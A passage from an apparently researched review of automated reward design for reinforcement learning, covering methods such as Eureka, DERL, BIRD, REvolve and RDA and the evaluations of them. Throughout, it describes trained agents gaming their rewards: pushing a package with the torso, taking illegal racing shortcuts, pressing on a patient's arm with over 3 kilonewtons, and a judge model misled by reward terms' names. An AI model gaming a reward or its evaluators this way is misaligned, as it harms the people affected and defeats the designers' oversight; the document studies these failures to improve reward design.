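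The first round has no roles. In the second, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, and the Guardian and the Evolver write two each. The Explorer's share then shrinks, and in the fifth round the other two roles write eight each. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8, but the Explorer's scores varied much more. This suggests that the role prompts changed what the model wrote.

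With the same language model and 80 candidates per search, R2E beat Eureka on all six standard tasks in its comparison. On a scale where 0 is the result of training on the metric and 1 is the result of the expert reward, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Most of that gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert reward rarely worked and R2E's always did. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13. R2E also had the highest average success rate on each of eight two-handed tasks.

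A permanent pool also preserves lucky scores, so a reward that did well by chance in one training run stays until five others beat it. In the meantime, the language model keeps building on it. Chang and colleagues retest the final winner on five random seeds, which gives a fairer estimate of its quality but can't recover a better reward dropped earlier.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps individual reward terms instead of complete programs. Each term's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the term's value followed the task metric during training. If every new version falls too far below the best earlier score, the search returns to the previous set of terms. On 17 tasks, the method beat earlier ones by 25.2 percent in locomotion and 6.6 percent in manipulation. However, a term's correlation with the task metric is only a rough guide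 to its usefulness. A term for forward speed will rise with distance in any successful run, even if the robot could reach that speed only because another term taught it to balance.

### Cheap tests before full training

Training an agent for every candidate remains the main expense. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduced it for a robot that moves through a crowd by testing candidates in three stages:

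- **Stored paths.** The first test trains no policy. It uses 100 recorded scenes with ten robot paths each. Simple rules rank the paths, giving priority to success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate's score is the rank correlation between this order and the order of the rewards it would give to the same paths. A language model evolves eight candidates for ten generations on this score.
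- **Short training.** Each of the eight candidates trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward after seeing the results. This happens 16 times.
- **Full training.** Each candidate trains a full policy for ten million steps, in three rounds.

The 128 short runs together take about a tenth as many steps as one full run. The search used 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 hours for CARD, an earlier method that also checks candidates on stored paths but then fully trains every one that passes. These are the results in the harder setting, where pedestrians can change their destination:

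| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent in people's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal most often, but it spent almost twice as much time in places where people were about to walk as the robot trained with the hand-written reward. All three searched rewards increased this time. The rules in EvoNav's first test ignore such intrusions. In the later stages, the language model received the intrusion figures and weighed them against success when it ranked the candidates, with no fixed formula for the trade-off.

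A quick test adds two ways for a search to go wrong. First, it can reject a good reward before fully training an agent on it. A reward whose benefits come late may score poorly after 8,000 steps. If a search scores 100 candidates with a quick test and fully trains only the top ten, it can easily lose the best one. This happens about half the time if the quick scores and the scores full training would give both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Zhao and colleagues cite correlations above 0.5 as a sign that their quick tests work. Retesting the top ten doesn't help once the best candidate has been rejected.

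Second, the search can exploit flaws in the quick test. The language model revises each reward to improve its score on the test, but the test may not reflect how an agent will behave after training on that reward. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for progress towards a goal would rank ordinary bicycle rides sensibly. If none of the stored rides went in circles, the test could not show that circling earns more reward. Full training would expose this problem, provided the task metric counts arrivals at the goal.

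Researchers can check for both problems by fully training a random sample of candidates, including some that the screening test rejected, and comparing the two rankings. Zhao and colleagues planned to report rank correlations between stages, but they instead present evidence that the scores have similar distributions, which doesn't establish that the rankings agree. If three rewards score 70, 80 and 90 on a screening test and 90, 80 and 70 after full training, the distributions are identical but the rankings are reversed.

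*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy for a similar problem. A model predicts how much a proposed change to a training procedure will help, and these predictions replace most real experiments. The method periodically corrects the model with results from selected real runs, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate.

### Reward search for mathematics training

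The same loop can search for rewards that train language models. Here the agent is a language model, and an episode is one written answer or one series of actions. Many projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and compares them. If answer *i* has reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

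Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong and the reward only checks correctness, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. This may be why the task metric can be a poor training reward even for a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool and compared three rewards. Rewarding only exact matches with the correct answer gave the worst results, even when performance was measured by exact matches.

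*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied a loop like Eureka's to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 rewards over five rounds. Each candidate was added to three fixed rewards for format and correctness and used to train a three-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. The best combination of rewards found by the search raised accuracy from 43.8 to 66.0 percent.

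The search rejected some harmful candidate rewards. One penalized the model for writing the correct answer in its reasoning, presumably to stop it from copying the answer. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning, then guessed, and its accuracy fell to 5.5 percent. The highest-scoring single reward gave credit for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its answers and found that correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than wrong ones, which makes the simplest form of padding unlikely.

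The search ranked all 50 candidates on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, then reported the winner's score on the same questions, so that score is not an independent test. If all the candidates were equally good, luck with the questions could raise the top score by up to about three percentage points, which is too little to explain most of the gain.

The metric also measured formatting as well as mathematics, because an answer without the right tags counted as wrong. One combination of three searched rewards scored 58.5 percent, against 66.0 percent for the best combination. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted a correct number anywhere in the output, the scores rose to 67.7 and 67.3 percent, so the whole difference came from formatting. They don't report a score under this looser rule for the model trained on the three fixed rewards alone, so some of the main gain may also come from formatting.

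Their headline measure, F1, does not help to separate the two. Every question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no readable answer. If *a* is the share of correct answers, F1 works out as

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

F1 therefore ranks rewards in exactly the same order as strict accuracy, so the reported rise in F1 from 0.609 to 0.795 is the same improvement as the rise in accuracy, measured on a different scale.

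### Training the proposer as well

GPT-4 and Kimi K2 received earlier results only as text in their prompts, and their weights never changed. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (DERL; Cheng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) also trains the language model that proposes rewards. This model has half a billion parameters and writes arithmetic formulas over a few simple checks instead of free-form code.

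In each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas. Each formula serves as the training reward for a separate policy, a larger language model that learns with GRPO. The program measures how often each policy succeeds on validation tasks, and that success rate becomes the reward for the formula's author. Let ψ be the proposer's weights, φ₁ to φ₈ the formulas, and v₁ to v₈ the success rates of their policies, with mean v̄ and standard deviation σ. Apart from GRPO's limits on large changes, each update moves ψ in the direction

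$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{v_i-\bar{v}}{\sigma}\;\nabla_\psi\log P_\psi(\phi_i)$$

Here P_ψ(φ_i) is the probability that the proposer writes the formula φ_i. Formulas that led to better policies than the others in the same step become more likely. The calculation needs only the formulas and their scores, whereas a meta-gradient has to pass through the policy's learning updates.

Tasks with many actions have four checks. The first, g₁, is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise. The policy also labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and a rule scores whether the action fits its label. g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the averages of these scores over the first, middle and last thirds of the episode, respectively.

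Suppose a policy completes a task in six steps with step scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The averages for the three parts are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the checks have the values (1, 0.5, 1, 0). One formula that the proposer found gives

$$g_1+\frac{g_2\,g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}=1+\frac{0.5\times1}{2}-\frac{0}{3}=1.25$$

The minus sign means that well-labelled actions at the end reduce the reward. With perfect step scores throughout, the same success would earn only 1.17. It is hard to see why a designer would want this, but the formula does ensure that the policy can never gain by giving up success for better labels, because a success earns at least 0.67 and a failure at most 0.5. A plain average of the four checks would not ensure this, since it gives 0.75 to a failure with perfect labels and 0.25 to a success with none.

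### Results on household, science and mathematics tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of DERL. In DERL-base, every candidate policy starts from the same untrained model, and a new policy then trains with the best formula from the last round. In DERL-full, the policies in each round continue from the previous round's best policy, as in PBT, so the search produces a sequence of formulas. A new policy then trains with these formulas in order.

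ALFWorld simulates a household in text, where an agent might have to put a watch in a safe. ScienceWorld has school science tasks such as measuring a melting point. The table shows success rates averaged over four seeds. "New types" are kinds of task the policy had not trained on.

| Training reward | ALFWorld, familiar types | ALFWorld, new types | ScienceWorld, familiar types | ScienceWorld, new types |
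|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of all four checks | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Hand-designed step reward (RLVMR) | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

DERL-base's advantage over the hand-designed reward is small on familiar task types and could be due to chance, but it is clearer on new types. Averaging the checks worked well on familiar household tasks but brought almost no improvement on new ones, perhaps because the policy learned labelling habits that suited only the tasks it had trained on.

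In mathematics, the checks were a correct answer, an answer in a box, labels such as "Step 1", and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. Cheng and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of harder problems, either alone or together with GSM8K. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training reward | Trained on MATH: GSM8K score | Trained on MATH: MATH score | Trained on both: GSM8K score | Trained on both: MATH score |
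|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | 82.9 | 59.1 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Correct answer and box | 83.9 | 56.8 | 86.4 | 55.9 |
| Average of all four checks | 83.6 | 54.9 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| DERL-base | 83.2 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| DERL-full | 84.1 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 60.2 |

Averaging the checks lowered the MATH score by 4.2 points in one case and 3.0 in the other, while the searched formulas raised it by 1.4 to 1.8 points. This may be because, under the average, a wrong answer with a box and step labels earns 0.5, the same as a correct answer with neither. Another formula that DERL found, g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄), gives the wrong answer 0.6 and the correct one 1.1. It still rewards formatting, but not enough to make up for a mistake. The gains over the correct-answer reward are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, so the evidence that averaging hurts is stronger than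 the evidence that the searched formulas help.

The search can also correct a badly defined check. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the box check on GSM8K, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which restored the original incentive. The final model scored 77.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent with the intact checks and 75.8 percent with the correct-answer reward.

### What the trained proposer learns and what it costs

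DERL-base trained between 40 and 128 policies per search. On ALFWorld, 16 outer steps with eight policies each meant 128 runs of 40 epochs, about as much training as 51 ordinary runs of 100 epochs. DERL-full divides one ordinary run among its rounds, so with eight candidates per round, its search takes about as much training as eight ordinary runs. Both versions add a final run. On GSM8K, four formulas per step worked as well as eight and halved the training needed for the search.

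Cheng and colleagues compared the trained proposer on GSM8K with two that did not learn, using the same number of training runs for each. The trained proposer's best reward gave 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for the best from GPT-4o, which saw earlier formulas and scores in its prompt, and 76.5 percent for the best from an untrained copy of the small proposer. This is good evidence that training the proposer helped, though only on one set of problems.

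Much of the proposer's improvement comes from avoiding formulas that fail. In one ALFWorld search, the first eight formulas had an average validation score of 0.44 because several produced errors or penalized success. By the fourth step, the average had risen to 0.87, but the best score had barely changed from about 0.9. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that when a language model learned to propose improvements to training code, the average result also rose but the best one did not.

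The proposer's update makes it hard to distinguish formulas with similar scores, because it divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, however small that is. In the first step of the ALFWorld search, a formula that scored 0.895 had an advantage of about +1.0, one that scored 0.850 had +0.9, and one that scored zero had −1.0, so the update strongly separated working formulas from broken ones. By the fourth step, the standard deviation was only about 0.02. The proposer wrote one formula three times in that step, and it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Dividing by the standard deviation turned the largest of these chance differences into a difference of roughly 0.75 in advantage, so by then the proposer was learning partly from noise.

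The formula from the worked example also appeared twice, scoring 0.859 in the second step and 0.898 in the fourth. DERL-base, which chooses the formula with the highest score in the last step, can therefore choose an ordinary one that had a lucky run.

At every training step, *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both a policy and the model that writes the criteria for grading it. The criteria-writing model is rewarded partly for criteria that expose remaining differences between answers. That signal arrives much sooner than DERL's, but it is less direct evidence that the criteria will train a better policy.

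### What separate data can and cannot catch

Cheng and colleagues randomly split the original training data, using 80 percent to train the candidate policies and 20 percent to validate them. They use the validation scores to train the proposer and select the final reward formula. They then discard all these policies, train a new one on the full training set with the selected formula, and evaluate it once on a separate test set.

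Because the validation tasks differ from the training questions, a formula doesn't score better by helping a policy memorize those questions. A lucky validation score may affect which formula is selected, but it doesn't enter the reported result. The final policy is also new, so the reward has to work again from the start of training. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) evolved an agent's instructions, rather than rewards, in ALFWorld and found that they overfitted without selection on separate tasks.

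The random split does not show whether a reward will work on different kinds of task, because the validation and training tasks are of the same kinds. DERL-full reached 98.2 percent on familiar types of ScienceWorld task but 31.3 percent on new ones. The final policy also starts from the same base model as the candidates, so the test does not show whether the reward would work for another learner.

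Splitting the tasks into training, validation and test sets also cannot reveal a fault in the success check, because all three sets use the same check. The mathematics check compares only the final answer with the correct one, so if a policy makes two mistakes that cancel out, its answer counts as correct in any set. A reward formula that encouraged such reasoning could score highest on the validation questions and do equally well on the test questions.

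## Tests of whether high-scoring rewards produce the intended behaviour

Watching a trained agent may reveal a fault in the success check that separate test tasks cannot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Anthropic Fellows Program, University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, October 2026) compared reward searches by score and then collected human ratings of the agents. Scores and ratings agreed well on simple robot-arm tasks, but on harder tasks some high-scoring agents behaved in ways that few designers would accept.

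### Six methods with similar budgets

Reward searches are hard to compare because each research group uses its own language model, learning algorithm and amount of training. Researchers therefore rebuilt 14 methods in one program, BIRD, and ran six of them: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all six methods used the same learning algorithm within each set of tasks. Each search trained eight agents in each of five rounds, except CARD, which trained four in total.

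The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks. In Meta-World, a robot arm pushes, opens or inserts objects, and MuJoCo provides standard control problems such as hopping. In Assistax, a robot arm helps a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. The HumanoidBench tasks were walking and crawling.

REvolve scored highest on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD scored lower, but by less than one might expect given that it used a tenth of the training. REvolve was designed around human judgement, but BIRD ran an automated version that selects rewards by score. REvolve's good result therefore supports its method of maintaining many candidate rewards, but does not test its use of human judgement.

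The researchers also switched on 30 design choices separately in Eureka, RDA and CARD, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that did best on its own training reward, even if it came from the middle of training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by whether their agents succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

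Most of the other choices, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or unclear effects. With 30 comparisons at the 95 percent level, about one choice would appear to help by chance even if none did, so one of the four apparent improvements may be due to chance.

A short search over such choices produced a new method, ERA-U. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one raised the success rate by 0.21. Like RDA, ERA-U searches without the benchmark score and uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to rate the agents. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reward that comes with the benchmark.

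ERA-S and ERA-U took first and second place over all 21 tasks. They kept those places when the researchers left out the seven tasks they had used during development, so the ranking does not depend on those tasks. The gain of 0.21 is harder to interpret, because a configuration that lacked one of ERA-U's design choices and used a third as many training steps gained only 0.01. The extra training may explain much of the difference.

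The searches succeeded without rediscovering the benchmark's own reward. The paper measured the distance between that reward and the best one from each round, on a scale where 0 means the two have the same optimal policies and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, the distances were 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. How close a reward was to the benchmark's barely predicted the agent's score, which is consistent with the optimal reward problem.

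### What the raters saw

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 videos of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion (whether the agent did the task) and, except on MuJoCo, naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). In this table, scores and ratings run from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Videos | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
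|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

A low correlation can mean that the score is wrong or that the raters could not see what mattered. On Assistax, the raters often could not tell whether the tool was touching the patient because the camera was too far away, and their marks were higher than the benchmark's. The correlation of 0.36 is therefore weak evidence against the metric. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave almost every agent a very low mark, which left little variation for any score to match. The averages are more informative there, with the benchmark's at a third of full marks and the raters' at a tenth.

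Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench agents earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward that comes with the environment, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters had worked on the paper and knew what it was investigating, so their expectations may have lowered the marks. They also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83 on the few videos both rated.

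Two other results depend much less on the raters. The researchers wrote scripts that made the humanoid hop along facing backwards or rock in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned agents. On Assistax, an agent that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

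The scripts prove that the reference reward cannot distinguish walking from some very different movements, but not that it scores those movements higher. The raters saw only agents from reward searches, with no ordinary walk for comparison. If an ordinary walk earns as much reward as the hopping, the strange gaits may just be easier to learn. If it earns less, the outer loop selects against walking. Scoring a recorded human gait or a good hand-built controller on the same reward would help settle which is the case.

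A better metric might also rule out one trick but not the other. The paper compared the methods on walking by average forward speed. A robot that rocks in place should score near zero on that measure if backward movement cancels forward movement, but the backward hopper would still score well.

### Failures and unstated preferences

The raters thought the agent had largely completed the task in 75 videos, but they gave 11 of these low marks for naturalness. Some of the low marks may reflect little more than taste, because a robot can do what its designer wants without moving like a person. For example, an arm that opens a drawer with an odd part of its gripper has still completed the task. On Meta-World, the raters were highly confident in only 60 percent of their naturalness ratings.

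One practical test is whether the designer would reject the agent after learning what it did. The force on the patient's arm is a failure of fidelity by this test, because anyone who gives the instruction to scratch an itch assumes, even if it is unstated, that the patient won't be injured. Rocking in place also fails, because the robot isn't walking. The backward hopper is less clear, since a researcher who only wants to know whether a simulated body can cross a room might accept it, while someone who plans to build the robot would worry about damage and falls.

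A behaviour that counts as a success on a benchmark can still be a failure if the designer has specified how to do the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied a humanoid that must deliver a package. The benchmark counts a success whenever the package reaches its target, even if the robot throws it, but their written instruction was to stand behind the package, keep contact and push. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package, which succeeded by the benchmark's metric but violated the instruction. A naturalness rating alone would not show which of these two standards the rater used.

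### Would a stronger search widen the gap?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesizes that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as reward searches improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The reasoning is that task descriptions usually state the goal but not how to reach it, so a better search will find more behaviours that score well in unintended ways.

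The paper's ratings do not yet support this hypothesis. Across the 214 videos rated for naturalness, agents with higher scores looked more natural (correlation 0.47). This may be because agents that fail at a task also tend to look strange. The hypothesis is about agents that already score well, and there are too few videos of them to test it.

A direct test would run the same search with, say, 10, 40 and 160 candidates, using only scores as feedback, and ask outside raters how natural the movements produced by the winning rewards look. If naturalness stayed level or rose with the scores, that would count against the hypothesis for those tasks. It would also count against the hypothesis if the strange movements disappeared when the same rewards trained agents for longer, because the learner would then be the cause. The test should also use weaker and stronger language models, because the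 paper used the same one to write every reward.

### Letting people choose the winner

If a formula misses part of what people want, people can compare the agents' behaviour directly. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards by changing or combining earlier ones. Ten evaluators then each compared 20 pairs of videos, about 30 to 40 seconds long, and ticked boxes to say what was good or bad. An Elo system turned their choices into scores for selecting rewards, and GPT-4 received their comments.

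After seven rounds, a new group of evaluators compared the best agents from several methods. "Formula" means that a hand-written score replaced the human choices:

| Agent | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human choices | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human choices | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
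| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The gaps between the two versions of REvolve imply that evaluators would choose the human-guided version's agent about 57 percent of the time in driving and 60 percent in the other two tasks. Both methods did better with human choices on all three tasks, but Hazra and colleagues ran only two seeds. The human-guided versions also gave GPT-4 more informative comments, so the gain may come partly from better proposals rather than better selection.

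The outer loop now optimizes how an agent looks to these evaluators in a short video. It can therefore favour agents that drive smoothly for 40 seconds but make rare, serious mistakes, or robots that use excessive force that isn't visible. Using new evaluators for the final comparison guards against the quirks of the first group, but not against flaws that the videos don't show.

The driving results show why evaluators need other checks besides ratings. The best agent's rating was almost as high as the human driver's. When Hazra and colleagues used that agent's reward to train new agents in heavier traffic, the new agents lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all of them. They still did better than agents trained with Eureka's or the experts' rewards, and the researchers suspect that the vision system missed oncoming cars. Whether the reward or the vision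 system was at fault, evaluators who had watched only the original setting could not have predicted the result.

### Vision-language models as judges

Human comparisons take time, so other searches use a model to judge the agents. RDA, the method of Lee and colleagues, first has GPT-5 divide the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, the model uses videos of every agent to score each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score, and the model revises it and, if necessary, one of the subtasks.

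In the package task, the robot soon delivered the box every time, but it did so by leaning its torso against the box. The judge detected that the hands were barely touching it. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with the torso earned no forward-movement reward. Over further rounds, the robot's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Eureka's reached 0.28. The success rate could not have guided this improvement because it had been perfect since early in the search.

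Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA's average alignment score was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, although RDA succeeded slightly less often. On two representative tasks, adding visual analysis to an improved version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. This is good evidence that the visual feedback brought behaviour closer to the instruction. However, another language model, GPT-4.1, rated alignment from videos. If both models miss the same fault, neither the search nor the evaluation will reveal it.

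RDA optimises for the judge's score on the current list of subtasks. The list can change between rounds, so a later reward can score higher because its list is easier, much as AutoRL could raise its path-following score by enlarging its waypoints. The judge also receives the candidate's reward code and the values of its terms, with instructions to use those values as evidence. If a term named "hand contact" is high whenever a hand is near the box, the judge may take the high value as proof of contact, and the outer loop will then favour the badly written term. Giving the judge measurements straight from the simulator would avoid this problem.

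Evidence from BIRD suggests that such a judge is least accurate on the best agents. On high-scoring videos, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, almost double its error on other videos. Human raters differed by about 0.23 on high-scoring videos. This comparison treats the benchmark score as correct, so some of the model's disagreement may be justified. The model was clearly wrong, however, to rate videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they looked at the videos themselves.

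*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much human help such a loop needs. The goal was an agent that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the researchers used five of them to train agents. GPT-4.1 described pairs of agents from videos and driving data, and a language model chose the better one in each pair. One of the researchers then watched the overall winner of these comparisons and wrote comments for the next round.

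Ten people familiar with the game agreed with one another on 78.5 percent of pairs, and the model agreed with them on 74.1 percent. The model's agreement was 71.5 percent with only the driving data and 63.0 percent with only video, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its judgement therefore came mostly from the driving data, which a person watching the race doesn't see.

Even with a judge whose agreement was nearly at the human level, the search did not always produce a valid agent. Ma and colleagues counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with an expert reward for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. They included time off the track because some agents had gained places through illegal shortcuts. All ten searches with human comments ended with a valid agent, but only three of ten did when a language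 model wrote the comments. The same kind of judge chose the winners in both cases, so the difference came from the comments the reward writer received about them.

Here the outer loop optimizes for the model's preferences, which are based on at most the first lap or the first three minutes of a four-lap race. The agent starts in last place, so this part of the race may not show how it behaves when it fights for the lead. An agent that forces rivals off the road only when fighting for the lead could still win the comparison. The search also evaluates agents after a fifth of the training that the final agent receives, and behaviour can change during the rest.

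### Asking for safety in the prompt

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed *DrEureka* to train agents in simulation that would also work on real robots. They point out that an agent can often raise its simulated score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search will tend to drop the reward terms that prevent this. Their prompt therefore asks GPT-4 for rewards that also encourage stable, smooth and safe movement, but they leave the rule for selecting rewards unchanged.

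The method also uses domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction during training so that the agent can cope with differences between the simulator and the world. These are the speeds of a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
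| DrEureka, safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, safety instruction | Designed by people | 1.35 |
| DrEureka, safety instruction | Designed by GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Designed by people | Designed by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the safety instruction helped. Neither agent trained with randomization, and only the one whose reward was generated with the instruction could walk in the real world. Each row uses a reward from a single search, though, so the difference may be partly due to luck. The third and fifth rows suggest that DrEureka's reward was about as good as the human one, and that DrEureka outperformed the human design mainly because of its randomization.

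The outer loop still optimises a fixed score in simulation, so it can keep weakening a torque penalty that slows the robot, as it could for a humanoid scored on distance. The safety instruction makes safe candidates more common but doesn't favour them when the search selects the best one. A longer search could therefore undo more of the instruction's effect. Tests on the real robot catch falls and motor shutdowns, but a five-metre track is too short to reveal slow wear.

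### Checking a reward against a human ranking

All of these methods train agents before anyone judges the result. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs only some recorded behaviour. A person ranks several episodes, the reward ranks the same episodes by their returns, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

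$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping does not change the result if the episodes in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

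Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs among these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This looks fairly high, even though the one error favours a car that crashes on every tenth trip. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a search that maximized it could get a few important comparisons wrong in order to get many trivial ones right.

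In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between two rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. They picked the one that trained better agents 93 percent of the time with the coefficient and 65 percent without it. However, Muslimani and colleagues had generated the supposed expert's ranking from the task metric, so the study shows that the coefficient can help people match a reward to a known metric, but not that the metric reflects what anyone wants.

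A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used one author's choices of the better landing in pairs of simulated moon landings. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights to match these choices. Six of them saw the coefficient, and five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts for the first group and 20 percent for the second. The groups were small, so the estimate is very rough. The second group's average and standard error match a case in which one person's reward always worked and the other four people's rewards never did.

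Muslimani and colleagues also used the coefficient as a training objective for a learned reward. On three standard tasks, this matched or beat the usual way of learning from preferences, and in Gran Turismo it captured different driving styles more distinctly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best learned reward will order every pair in the data correctly, but the proof doesn't cover behaviour that is missing from the data. If every video in the ranking shows a robot scratching a patient gently, a reward that ignores force can get a perfect coefficient and still train an agent that hurts the patient.

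The Gran Turismo search had the same problem on a smaller scale. Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to discard five of every ten rewards before training. But the coefficient predicted which agents the judge would prefer only after about 100 comparisons, and their searches collected at most 40.

A low coefficient does not make a reward useless for training either. Sorg's best reward for agents with short lives ranked worms above fish, so a check against the designer's ranking would have rejected it. The coefficient may be better suited to checking the task metric, which is supposed to express what the designer wants. A designer could rank a dozen varied videos before the search and compare that ranking with the metric's ranking. After the search, the designer would need to add videos of the winning agents and rank again, because those agents may use a trick that the earlier videos don't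 show. For the robot that scratches an itch, the videos would also have to show the force on the patient's arm.
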